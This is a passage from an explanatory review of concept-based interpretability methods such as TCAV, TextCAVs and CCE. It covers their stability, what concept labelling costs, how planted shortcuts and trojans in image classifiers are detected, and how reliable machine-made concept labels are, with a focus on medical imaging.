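For a stable CAV, needed for example to remove a bias from a model, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as the computer can handle. For a stable score, they prefer several modest runs, because the variance of the average falls in inverse proportion to the number of runs. They tested this with 2,000 random images in total. In their experiments, doubling the number of runs took about 1.5 times as long. They recommend recalculating the numbers for each new network or layer.

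Averaging, like the theorem, doesn't account for the choice of concept images. Five hundred runs with the same 30 pictures of arms show whether the score depends on the random images, but not whether another 30 pictures of arms would give a different score. A user can check this by drawing a different subset of the concept set for each run, as Brenner and colleagues did with their brain recordings.

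Repetition can even create false confidence. Pfau and colleagues applied TCAV to two concepts that should be irrelevant to the class, colour for "apron" and texture for "great white shark". Under the usual t-test, both were significant in every layer tested. They proposed a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept images, trains CAVs on the shuffled sets, and checks whether the real score is more extreme than the scores from those CAVs. Combined with a new sensitivity measure that takes a larger step along the CAV, this test gave no false alarms after correction for multiple tests.

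The permutation test was not enough by itself, because with TCAV's original sensitivity measure it still flagged texture for sharks in 60 per cent of cases before the correction. Some of these results could be real, since nobody knows for certain that the network ignores colour in aprons. But finding every layer significant doesn't help to decide which concepts matter, and collecting more random images would not fix that.

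### How much depends on the choice of images

Two image sets of the same size can define stripes quite differently. Martin tried pictures labelled "banded" instead of "striped" for zebras. Both sets show stripes of some kind, but the TCAV score for "banded" was 0 in the later layer.

A single picture can matter too. In most of the "striped" examples, the texture filled the whole frame, and the support vector machine classified only 44 of 150 zebra photographs as striped. After Martin added one photograph with stripes only in the centre, that number rose to 136, and the TCAV score rose from 0.54 to 0.61. Support vector machines are unusually sensitive to outliers, so the results would probably have changed less with other methods. A user can exploit this sensitivity to correct a CAV that is too narrow, but one badly chosen picture could distort a CAV just as much.

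The largest differences come from changing the whole dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained one scene-classification network with two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts. They chose 32 concepts that each appeared in more than 1 per cent of the combined images, trained a CAV for each concept on each dataset, and compared the two. The table shows five concepts picked at random. The AUC measures how well a CAV ranks images with the concept above images without it, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

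| Concept | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs | AUC, Pascal | AUC, ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.27 | 93 | 97 |
| Box | 0.09 | 80 | 83 |
| Pole | 0.06 | 79 | 89 |
| Bag | 0.01 | 75 | 79 |
| Rock | −0.02 | 83 | 93 |

The average similarity over all 32 concepts was about 0.08, so the two CAVs for a concept were almost perpendicular. Yet most of them recognised the concept well in their own collection. This is possible because many of a network's activations can respond to a rock, and the linear classifier may rely on different ones depending on what else is in the pictures.

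A shortage of images is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement. One per cent of the two collections is about 300 images, far more than the 4 that gave Martin a similarity of at least 0.75 within a single set of stripe images. The two studies used different networks and concepts, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, and some of the disagreement may be noise. But the gap is so large that the source of the images probably matters more than whether there are 50 or 300 of them.

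Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the contents of the collections are responsible. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images. The team found similar disagreements with other methods. One method explained the class "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. Another method labels individual neurons, and 60 of the 123 it labelled received very different labels from the two collections.

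The study compares the directions of the CAVs rather than their TCAV scores, so it doesn't show how often a user would reach the opposite conclusion about a class. Brenner and colleagues found consistently high scores for epileptic spikes with recordings from two different sources, so a change of source isn't always harmful. Still, Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. For a hospital, this limits the savings from reusing public labels, because pictures of other patients taken with other cameras may define a different CAV.

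Anyone who can alter the concept set can also tamper with the result, because the CAV depends directly on those images.

### What 50 examples can cost

A hospital that labels its own images first has to find examples of the concept. Finding 50 examples can take much longer than labelling 50 images, because most images will not show the concept.

Suppose the hospital wants to test 20 concepts with 50 positive examples each, and that each concept appears in 2 per cent of its images. It needs a shared pool of about 50 / 0.02 = 2,500 images. A reader has to answer yes or no for every concept in every image, which makes 50,000 labels. At 5 seconds each, this takes about 69 hours. Specialists often disagree about such signs, so the hospital may want three readers to label everything, which would take 208 hours in total.

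In general, with $K$ concepts, $m$ positive examples of each, a frequency $p$, $t$ seconds per label and $R$ readers, the number of hours is

$$\frac{K \cdot m \cdot t \cdot R}{3600 \cdot p}$$

The table gives the hours for one reader, with 20 concepts and 5 seconds per label.

| Positive examples per concept | Concept in 10% of images | In 2% | In 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 14 | 139 |
| 30 | 8 | 42 | 417 |
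| 50 | 14 | 69 | 694 |
| 200 | 56 | 278 | 2,778 |

The labelling effort depends as much on how common the concept is as on how many examples are needed. An expert must review as many images to find 50 examples of a common sign as to find 10 of a sign that is five times rarer. This is a problem for finding faults, because the user may be worried about a rare artefact.

The estimate of 2,500 images is also a little low. It gives an average of 50 positives per concept, so by chance about half the concepts would fall short. For a roughly 90% chance that all 20 concepts reach 50 positives, the hospital would need about 3,500 images and 97 hours per reader.

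Twenty concepts is a reasonable number. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations on 125 people, and most wanted no more than 32 concepts. As the list grew from 8 concepts to 32, the share of the concepts in an image that people recognised fell from 72 per cent to 57 per cent.

One advantage of the shared pool is that it provides images that readers have marked as lacking each concept. The user can try these as the contrast set when random images don't work, as with the melanoma classifier. Labelling also takes much less work if the user can find positives without looking through everything. A search engine found them for the dumbbell test and a simple rule about pixels found them for "red", but neither method is likely to find irregular streaks in a hospital's archive.

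If someone thinks of a new concept later, the readers have to go through the pool again. With 2,500 images, this takes each reader about 3.5 hours, however simple the concept is. If the concept is a ruler at the edge of the photograph, the hospital can give the job to someone who isn't a dermatologist.

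## Whether the concepts behind a fault can be listed in advance

Kim and colleagues present TCAV as a way to test hypotheses, so somebody must suspect a concept before it can be tested. A hospital, for example, can estimate the cost of labelling images of rulers only after somebody has thought of rulers. This may limit the search for faults more than the cost of the images does. Faults that nobody suspects are therefore the most likely to remain undetected until the model is in use.

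One reply is that a user who can test thousands of typed phrases doesn't need to suspect a particular fault beforehand and can just look at the highest-scoring phrases. This works if the list contains a phrase close enough to the fault, that phrase stands out from the others, and the person reading the results recognises that it points to a fault. Researchers have tested these conditions mainly by planting faults in models and trying to find them.

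### A list taken from radiologists' reports

Nicolson and colleagues planted a shortcut in a chest X-ray classifier to see whether TextCAVs, their text-defined version of TCAV, would expose it. They removed from the MIMIC-CXR training set every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. The remaining patients with atelectasis all had a device, so a classifier could learn to detect the device instead of the disease. Devices are also easier to detect. A separate classifier reached an AUC of 0.92 for devices, while the standard model reached 0.73 for atelectasis (0.5 is chance).

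The team trained one classifier on the biased data and another on the full data. For each class, they then used TextCAVs to rank 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports and read the top 50.

| Among the top 50 sentences | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis: sentences about support devices | 13 | 44 |
| Atelectasis: share relevant to the class | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| No finding: share relevant | 0.74 | 0.76 |
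| Enlarged heart: share relevant | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Fluid in the lungs: share relevant | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Fluid around the lungs: share relevant | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change is large and mostly confined to the class with the planted shortcut. In the biased model, the top five sentences for atelectasis were all about devices, for example "ET and NG tubes positioned appropriately". A radiologist who saw only those five would probably become suspicious, even without a second model for comparison.

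The 13 device sentences in the standard model are harder to interpret. Very ill patients may often have both a tube and a collapsed lung, in which case the standard model could have learned a milder version of the same shortcut. The ranking is also noisy, so some of the 13 may be there by chance. A user with only the standard model would have to decide whether 13 out of 50 indicates a fault.

Nobody had to think of tubes when compiling the list, because radiologists routinely record where a tube ends. Reusing this expert work had a good chance of succeeding because the researchers chose a shortcut that the reports describe.

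For other shortcuts, the outcome would depend on how often radiologists mention them. If a fraction $q$ of all the sentences in the reports refers to a feature, the chance that a random sample of 5,000 includes at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{5000}$$

The chance that a feature appears in the sample of reports is over 99 per cent if one sentence in 1,000 mentions it, about 63 per cent if one in 5,000 does, and about 10 per cent if one in 50,000 does. If radiologists never mention the feature, such as a letter that one hospital's machine prints in the corner of the image, the chance is zero however large the sample is.

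### Finding secret trojans

A competition in 2024 came closer to the real problem because the organisers kept some of the faults secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the task and the results. (SaTML is a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.) The target model was an ImageNet classifier with 16 trojans, each aimed at one class. For instance, a fork in the picture often made the model predict "cicada".

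| Type of trigger | Triggers | How often they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted onto the image | smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Real object in the scene | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |
| Real object, kept secret | spoon, carrot, chair, potted plant | 18–40% |

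In the first challenge, the teams knew the 12 triggers that were not secret and had to produce pictures or captions to help other people identify them. For each trojan, 100 people chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The best method tested before the competition had scored 49 per cent. In the second challenge, the teams had to name the four secret triggers themselves.

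TextCAVs took third place. Nicolson (2024) gives the fullest account in a doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*. For the first challenge, Nicolson measured how sensitive the model with the trojans and a clean model were to each word on a list from a language model. He then showed people the five words for which the sensitivity of the model with the trojans most exceeded that of the clean model. On average, only 29 per cent of people identified the trigger. The figure ranged from 8 to 74 per cent across the 12 trojans, and was below chance for four of them.

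In the second challenge, however, Nicolson named all four secret triggers. He started from the same list, looked for words that seemed odd for the class, and tested related words. The list didn't have to include the trigger, only a word close enough to suggest what to test next. This is strong evidence for the reply that people don't need to suspect a particular concept beforehand if concepts are easy to obtain, although a person still had to choose which related words to test.

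The organisers had made the search easier by telling the teams which classes the secret trojans affected. The top five words for four classes come to 20 words. Someone who didn't know the classes would have to read 5,000 words for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and decide which words deserved a follow-up. The search was also easier because the secret triggers were everyday objects with short names.

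Yun's team found all four secret triggers without a list of concepts. They trained an image generator to produce patches that would make the model predict the affected class when pasted onto a picture. They then named what they saw in the patches, such as a "flowerpot" for the potted plant trigger. The same method beat the earlier record in the first challenge. Two other teams that generated images from the model named three of the four triggers.

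Unlike ACE, these methods can find a trigger that never appears in the user's images, because they generate it from the model. A person still has to recognise the result, but only after the search. However, Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered one of these methods, found that the normal features of a class tended to obscure subtler ones, such as trojans, in the generated images.

Style triggers remained difficult for every approach. Nicolson thought TextCAVs would probably not have found the secret trojans if they had been styles. A list can contain the right phrase and still fail to expose the fault. A long list could easily include ordinary phrases such as "jellybeans" and "wood grain", so missing words can't be the whole explanation. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be poor at interpreting styles, or that people may be unable to recognise these triggers from the explanations.

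### When there is no clean model

Nicolson's comparison with a clean model solved a problem that any long list creates. The highest-ranked concepts for a class are usually legitimate, and an abnormal one may be far below them. Ranking by the increase in sensitivity removes whatever the two models have in common:

$$\Delta_{c,k} = S_{c,k}^{\text{suspect}} - S_{c,k}^{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose that, for the class "cicada", the sensitivity to "insect" is 3.0 in both the clean model and the suspect one, while the sensitivity to "fork" is 0.2 in the clean model and 1.4 in the suspect one. "Insect" comes first if the user ranks concepts by sensitivity in the suspect model, but ranking by the increase over the clean model puts "fork" first, because its sensitivity rose by 1.2 and that of "insect" did not change.

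Anyone can download a clean ImageNet model, but a hospital that has bought a classifier for its own type of scan will rarely have a clean model to compare it with. It could train one, but this takes a large set of labelled scans, and the comparison only exposes faults that the new model doesn't share. If both models learned from images in which most patients with the disease have a tube, both will be sensitive to tubes and the difference will be small. Another network trained on the same photographs would probably also rely on the basketball jerseys that ACE found. The method is therefore much better at finding trojans, which an attacker adds to one model, than shortcuts that come from the data.

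Without a clean model, somebody has to remove the expected concepts by hand. Nicolson and colleagues think a human expert should ideally go through the ranking and test further hypotheses anyway. This worked for the planted X-ray shortcut because sentences about devices had displaced nearly everything else. A weaker shortcut might account for only a few of the top 50 entries, and the expert would have to pick them out from the rest. The team that generated images also used a clean model, so the problem affects their approach as well as lists of words.

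### Starting from the model's mistakes

A user can also narrow the search by starting with images that the model gets wrong. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, take a misclassified image and calculate which concepts, if added or removed, would correct the prediction. Their method, CCE, uses a library of 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. They trained each CAV on 100 images with the concept and 100 without it, and kept the 168 concepts whose linear classifiers were at least 70 per cent accurate. Building the library from scratch would take up to 34,000 labelled images, but many of the concepts came from Broden, and the same library can be used with many models.

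Let $f(x)$ be the activations of the misclassified image, $h$ the rest of the network and $y$ the correct class. The rows of $\tilde{C}$ are the CAVs, each scaled to the largest amount of the concept seen in the training images. CCE looks for the weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}\big(y,\, h(f(x) + w\tilde{C})\big) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert w \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{\min} \le w \le w^{\max}$$

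The first term is small when the altered activations lead to the correct class. The next two keep the changes few and small. The limits on $w$ stop the method from adding a concept the image already shows or removing one it lacks. If a network misclassifies a dog as a cat and CCE gives "snow" a large positive weight, adding snow would help the network to recognise the dog, which suggests that it has learned to associate dogs with snow.

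The researchers tested this on 20 planted shortcuts. In each case, they trained a network to recognise five kinds of animal, using images in which one kind always appeared with the same object or background, such as dogs with snow or cats with keyboards. They then applied CCE to 50 misclassified images that lacked that object or background.

| Method | Planted shortcut in the top three concepts | Typical rank |
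|---|---|---|
| CCE | 95% | 1.9 |
| CCE, testing one concept at a time | 91% | 2.0 |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% | 4.6 |
| CCE on a network without the shortcut | 4% | 32 |
| Conceptual sensitivity, as in TCAV | 0.3% | 77 |
| Random choice | 2% | 83 |

CCE almost always identified the shortcut, and it rarely identified the same concept in a network that had not learned it. Conceptual sensitivity did no better than chance. Abid and colleagues point out that TCAV combines the sensitivities of many images and that one image's sensitivity was never meant to explain a single mistake, so this comparison doesn't test TCAV scores. CCE also identified the shortcut in most of the 20 cases when only about a fifth of the training images contained it.

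The medical tests were equally successful. One network classified skin conditions, and its training images of allergic contact dermatitis included 259 on the lightest skin and 24 on dark skin. For 23 of 24 misclassified images of this condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts that CCE would most reduce. Another network had learned to detect collapsed lungs from frontal X-rays only. It misclassified 150 X-rays taken from the side, and CCE ranked "lateral view" as the main reason for every error. But the researchers knew what the two models might struggle with and had added both concepts to the library specially for these tests. A user looking for unsuspected faults would not know which concepts to add.

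*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is an interactive tool that shows users misclassified images before they choose any concepts, so that they can compare the images and spot patterns. A user who notices that many of the cats mistaken for dogs are on grass can group the grassy parts of these images into a concept and measure its association with each class. Ahn and colleagues call this a misleading association. They also look for missing associations, as when a model has never seen a black cat and fails to recognise one. A user would have little reason to list "black" in advance as an abnormal concept for cats, but might notice it after seeing several misclassified black cats.

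Both methods need mistakes, and a shortcut may cause none in a hospital's data. On ordinary test images, the biased X-ray classifier had an AUC for atelectasis of 0.68, compared with 0.73 for the standard model. On images with the same bias as its training data, the biased classifier's AUC rose to 0.81. A hospital whose patients had the same pattern of tubes and collapsed lungs could therefore conclude that the biased model was unusually good.

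### When the library lacks the right concept

To test what happens when the true concept is missing, Abid and colleagues also removed the planted shortcut from the library, ran CCE again, and listed the five concepts with the highest average rank.

| Animal and missing shortcut | Top five concepts without it |
|---|---|
| Dog, bed | sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Cat, keyboard | cat, computer, inside arm, paper, faucet |
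| Dog, snow | mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Elephant, building | horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |
| Bear, chair | food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |

The researchers concluded that the remaining concepts nearly always hint at the missing one. This is convincing for the bed and the keyboard. For snow, a user might guess that the network associates dogs with roads, and for the chair, the listed concepts suggest a laid table more than a chair. The hints are easier to see for a reader who already knows the answer, and the researchers did not ask anyone to guess it. A user also can't tell from the output whether the true concept is in the library, because CCE ranks neighbouring concepts just as it would rank a real cause.

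A hint is much more useful if the user can follow it up quickly. With TextCAVs, someone who sees "mountain" can try "snow", "ice" and "hiking" within a minute, whereas a library like that of Abid and colleagues needs another 200 images for each new concept.

In the skin experiments, CCE sometimes returned absurd concepts such as "water" or "ashcan". Abid and colleagues think that these may resemble skin textures missing from the library, and say that users can easily discard them. Discarding them could be a mistake for someone looking for faults. If the library has no concept for a fault, an absurd one may be the only sign of it. Janizek and colleagues discovered the blue and purple ink on skin lesions in a similar way, after wondering why "tattoo" should count towards cancer.

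### A high score that belongs to another concept

Neighbours can score highly because CAVs are often entangled. Nicolson and colleagues call a concept's CAV entangled with a second concept if images that show the second concept align more closely with the CAV than images that don't. Entanglement often comes from the data. In their study of red triangles, when every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When all triangles were red and nothing else was, the two CAVs were almost the same.

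The slight similarity in the second case was enough to give "red" a high score for a class that didn't depend on colour. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the CAV for a listed concept is a mixture of the direction $u$ for that concept and the direction $z$ for an unlisted one:

$$v = a\,u + b\,z, \qquad \nabla h \cdot v = a\,(\nabla h \cdot u) + b\,(\nabla h \cdot z)$$

If the model does not use the listed concept, $\nabla h \cdot u$ is zero and only the second term remains. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of the sensitivities, so the listed concept gets the same score as the unlisted one for any positive $b$, whether 0.5 or 0.05. Real CAVs also contain noise, which would outweigh a very small $b$.

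Suppose the doctors at a hospital who mark a lesion with ink usually also place a ruler beside it. The model relies on the ink, but the hospital has listed only "ruler" as a concept, and it scores 0.95. The staff crop the rulers out of the training images and retrain the model, which still relies on the ink. The high score was a useful warning that something was wrong, but it led them to fix the wrong thing. They could have found the cause by erasing the ruler from some images and the ink from others and comparing the predictions, but only if somebody had noticed the ink.

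Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking the cosine similarity between the CAVs of related concepts and being cautious about high scores. They name nine published studies that could have benefited from considering entanglement, including one by Lucieri and colleagues on skin lesions. But the check requires a CAV for both concepts, so it can reveal that "ruler" and "ink" are entangled only if both are on the list.

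### An alert for unknown causes

Kim and colleagues briefly suggested a way to detect that something is wrong without naming it. A user would keep a dictionary of concepts and record the usual distribution of their TCAV scores for each class. If a batch of suspicious images produced a different distribution, the user would get an alert.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on adversarial examples, which are images altered, often invisibly, to make a network predict a wrong class. They used two sets of images designed to be classified as zebras. One set looked like random noise, and the other consisted of photographs of other things with imperceptible changes. The network classified 100 per cent of the first set and 99 per cent of the second as zebras, but the TCAV scores for both sets were distributed differently from those for real zebras. The researchers warned that this difference might not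 be enough to build a defence on.

The same idea might work for some trojans. If a fork makes a model predict "cicada", the model's sensitivity to wings or bark may differ from usual in pictures with forks, and the user wouldn't need to have listed forks as a concept. Kim and colleagues did not test this. It could not work with TextCAVs at the penultimate layer, because the sensitivity there is the same for every image, so the user would have to use an earlier layer.

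An alert would be much less useful for detecting shortcuts. If most of the zebra photographs used to record the usual scores carry a watermark, the user has already recorded its influence as normal. New pictures with the watermark would raise no alarm, while pictures of zebras without it might. Even a correct alert would not identify the cause, so somebody would still have to work out what the flagged images had in common.

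## Whether machine-made labels can replace expert labels

Experts must search the hospital's images again for each new suspicion about a model, whereas GPT-4.1 labelled up to 1,000 images per concept for about $0.14. If such labels were good enough, concept examples would cost almost nothing. That depends on how often the machine is wrong and on the pattern of its mistakes.

### How a machine labels an image

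The simplest method, embedding similarity, uses CLIP's similarity between the image and the phrase as the label, as LG-CAV does. This gives a score instead of a yes or no, so the user has to choose a cut-off or take the highest-ranked images. Its accuracy is also limited by how well CLIP matches the phrase to images. Captions on the internet rarely mention a blue-whitish veil, and CLIP is weak on small details.

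An open-vocabulary detector, such as Grounding DINO or OWLv2, takes an image and a phrase and returns boxes around the regions that match, each with a confidence score. The user counts the concept as present if a score is high enough. The boxes make mistakes easier to spot. However, these detectors mainly find objects, and many medical signs are textures or arrangements.

The user can also ask a multimodal model such as GPT-4o whether the image shows the concept. This suits concepts that need a full sentence to describe. However, in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) warn that such models can hallucinate and give inconsistent answers. They compared machine labels with human annotations on three datasets and found that the two can differ noticeably, even when experts had written the concept descriptions.

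To measure one weakness of detectors, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, paired 236 correct descriptions of ordinary photographs with false ones. Each false description had the same objects in a different relation, such as "dog resting beside a frisbee" for "dog jumping to catch a frisbee".

| | GPT-4o | OWLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| True phrases marked as present | 89.4% | 99.6% |
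| False phrases marked as present | 19.5% | 97.0% |
| True phrase scored above its false partner | 82.6% | 53.8% |

OWLv2 detected the dog and the frisbee and marked almost everything as present. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4o, which had also helped write the phrases. Still, OWLv2's result is worrying for dermatology, because a detector that responds to "streaks" but not to the adjective would put regular and irregular streaks in the same concept set.

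### What carries over from bottleneck models

Most of the recent evidence on machine labels comes from concept bottleneck models, whose builders need labels for every concept. Much of it also applies to TCAV. A post-hoc bottleneck model leaves a trained network unchanged and fits a linear classifier for each concept to the network's activations. The weights of that classifier are a CAV, so bad labels can affect the CAVs used in TCAV in the same way.

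The accuracy of the finished bottleneck model is much less informative, because its last layer can compensate for wrong concepts. Some builders also retrain the network itself, so their results are weak evidence about a model a hospital has already bought.

Labelling errors can also matter less for TCAV than for a bottleneck model. A bottleneck model typically needs labels for its whole training set, while a CAV may need only 50 good examples, so the user can keep only the 50 images labelled with the highest confidence. However, these may all be textbook cases, which would give a CAV for an unusually narrow version of the concept.

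### Random and systematic errors

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* tested machine labels on artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, for which the researchers knew every true label. The network had learned to recognise these shapes in pictures containing several, and the new task was to classify pictures containing only one. The researchers trained the concept classifiers on labels from different sources, then measured how well the classifiers recognised the true concepts.

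They also predicted the class with a trained last layer, which could adapt to faulty concepts, and with a fixed rule from the true concepts to the class, which could not. The last column of the table compares each concept's direction with one fitted to the complete set of true labels.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, fixed rule | Cosine similarity |
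|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% | 0.47 |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% | 0.02 |
| CLIP similarity | 56% | 99% | 54% | 0.05 |
| DINOv3 similarity | 58% | 100% | 78% | 0.05 |
| Grounding DINO detections | 85% | 100% | 4% | 0.02 |

None of the failures showed up with the trained layer. With the fixed rule, the random noise did almost no harm, but the machine labels did a great deal. Grounding DINO had the best concept accuracy of the three machine labellers, but its class accuracy was close to the 3 per cent expected from guessing. It often missed concepts that were present, which the researchers attribute to the difference between the natural photographs it was trained on and geometric shapes on a white background. If most concepts are absent from most pictures, a labeller that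 usually marks concepts "absent" can be right most of the time, but the fixed rule depends on the concepts that are present.

Random mistakes did little damage for the reason given earlier: they shorten a CAV without systematically turning it. Systematic mistakes do turn it. Suppose a machine labels pictures of water as "boat" even when there is no boat, and that these make up a fraction $s$ of the concept examples. With $\mu_0$ for the average activations of random images, the difference of means is then

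$$(1-s)(\mu_{\text{boat}} - \mu_0) + s(\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_0)$$

If the two differences are equally long and perpendicular, and 40 per cent of the examples are wrong, the CAV turns by about 34 degrees towards water. A classifier that relied on water could therefore get a high score for "boat". Collecting more images with the same machine would not correct this.

The study states the general condition for harmless errors. With $\tilde{c}(x)$ for the machine's label, $c^*(x)$ for the true one and $f(x)$ for the network's activations, it is

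$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x))\, f(x)\big] = 0$$

This holds if the labels are right, or if the mistakes don't correlate with any activation. The mistakes of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO did correlate with activations, both on the shapes and on 50 human-labelled attributes of bird photographs. Randomly flipping 40 per cent of the labels produced no such correlation. On the shapes, the average correlation was 0.152 for CLIP, 0.155 for DINOv3 and 0.142 for Grounding DINO. The researchers suggest choosing the labeller with the lowest correlation, but that would be Grounding DINO, which did worst under the fixed rule. A user should probably also check how many mistakes a labeller makes and whether they are mostly misses.

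The cosine similarities make it harder to apply the table to TCAV. The classifiers fitted to randomly corrupted labels recognised the concepts almost perfectly, yet their directions were nearly perpendicular to the reference. A TCAV score depends on the direction, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee a sensible score, and the researchers did not compute TCAV scores. The label noise may not be the cause of the different directions, because the researchers fitted them with a different procedure from the one used for the first two rows and did not report results for that procedure with perfect labels.

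Similarity can also be high when accuracy is low. When the team used true labels on pictures in which several objects shared the concept, the similarity was 0.97 but the concept accuracy was only 70 per cent, presumably because the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was in the wrong place. This problem would not affect a CAV, which has no cut-off.

The second row of the table shows a risk for a hospital that reuses correct public labels instead of machine-made ones. The study describes a way to check for this risk without concept labels for the hospital's own images. The user trains a simple classifier to tell the borrowed images from the hospital's own. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated distance between the two collections is $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, which is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it makes no errors. Across pairs of image collections, the correlation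 between this distance and the loss of accuracy was above 0.9 for the shapes and above 0.85 in a test with birds and Broden.

### Why "not queried" does not mean "absent"

Searching every image for thousands of phrases is slow, so builders often restrict the list. For an ImageNet model with 4,751 concepts, Shi and colleagues had a language model propose concepts for each class. OWLv2 then searched each image only for the concepts proposed for its class, and they treated all other concepts as absent during training.

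In a human audit of 453 pairs of images and concepts, drawn from 151 images, people judged 90.7 per cent of OWLv2's positive labels to be correct. They also checked concepts that OWLv2 had not searched for but to which the bottleneck model responded strongly, and found that 72.9 per cent of these were visibly present. It is therefore a mistake to treat a concept as absent because OWLv2 did not search for it.

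Neither figure gives the overall error rate. The 90.7 per cent covers only positive labels, so it doesn't show how many concepts OWLv2 missed. The 72.9 per cent comes from concepts with high activations, which are more likely to be present than a typical concept off the list, but it still shows that many of the zeros were false.

Shi and colleagues recommend treating such concepts as unknown and leaving them out of the training loss. When they did this, an average of 106 more concepts per image had activations above 0.5, although some of these may be wrong. Class accuracy hardly changed (81.4 per cent compared with 81.9 per cent), so a builder who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

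The false zeros are especially harmful to someone looking for faults because they correlate with the class. Suppose the list of phrases for melanoma includes "ruler" and the list for ordinary moles does not. Every image labelled "ruler" then shows a melanoma, and all the mole images count as having no ruler, even those that have one. A CAV trained on these labels would point partly towards melanoma, so its high score for that class would be very weak evidence that the model relies on rulers. The user can avoid this by running the same phrases on images of every class. If that is too slow, the contrast set should contain only images that the machine has checked for the concept, or ordinary random images, where a rare concept will seldom appear.

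### Letting experts label a few hundred images

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called VH-CBM, in which experts label a small number of images and a computer spreads their labels to the rest. The computer only has to place similar images close together, so it no longer has to interpret terms such as "irregular streaks".

An image model, either CLIP or DINOv3, first turns every image into a vector. For each concept, a statistical method called a Gaussian process then estimates the labels of new images from those of their labelled neighbours. The influence of a labelled image at $z$ on a new one at $z'$ depends on the distance between them:

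$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

The method learns $\alpha$ and $\rho$ from the data. If both are 1, the value is 0.61 for a neighbour at distance 1 and 0.01 for one at distance 3. The estimate for an image far from every labelled one is therefore uncertain, and the method uses this uncertainty to choose what the experts label next.

The experiments began with 40 fully labelled images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. The method selects individual questions, each about one concept in one image, rather than whole images. For a collection of faces with 39 concepts, it drew 95 images at random in each round, which gave 3,705 possible questions, and requested labels for the 2,340 with the least certain predictions. Labelling 60 complete images would take the same number of labels.

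The table compares the resulting concept predictions with people's labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. A model that always answers "absent" scores lower on F1 than on plain accuracy. The machine-label column shows the best of three bottleneck models that used no human concept labels.

| Dataset | Share of images labelled | Machine labels only | Ordinary model, same number of labels | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINOv3 | Ordinary model, all labels |
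|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial 3D shapes | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

With CLIP, VH-CBM beat the best machine-labelled model by 3 to 34 points. In some cases it matched or exceeded an ordinary bottleneck model with all the labels, probably because it starts from a powerful image model. Its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the concepts it gives a probability of 0.8 are present. Its average calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.77 or more for one of the models that relied on CLIP's scores.

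Carefully choosing which images to label contributed little. When Debole and colleagues labelled random images instead, the F1 scores with CLIP fell by only 1 to 3 points, and those with DINOv3 stayed the same or rose. On faces and skin lesions, a simple linear classifier on DINOv3's vectors did about as well as the Gaussian process. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a few hundred reliable labels and a good image model, so a hospital could start with a much simpler method.

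Labelling 340 images for 20 concepts requires 6,800 labels, or about 9 hours at 5 seconds each, compared with 69 hours for the pool of 2,500. But these datasets favour the method, because their concepts are present in 12 to 22 per cent of cases on average. If a sign appears in 2 per cent of a hospital's images, 340 random images contain about seven examples. At 0.2 per cent, there is an even chance that they contain none.

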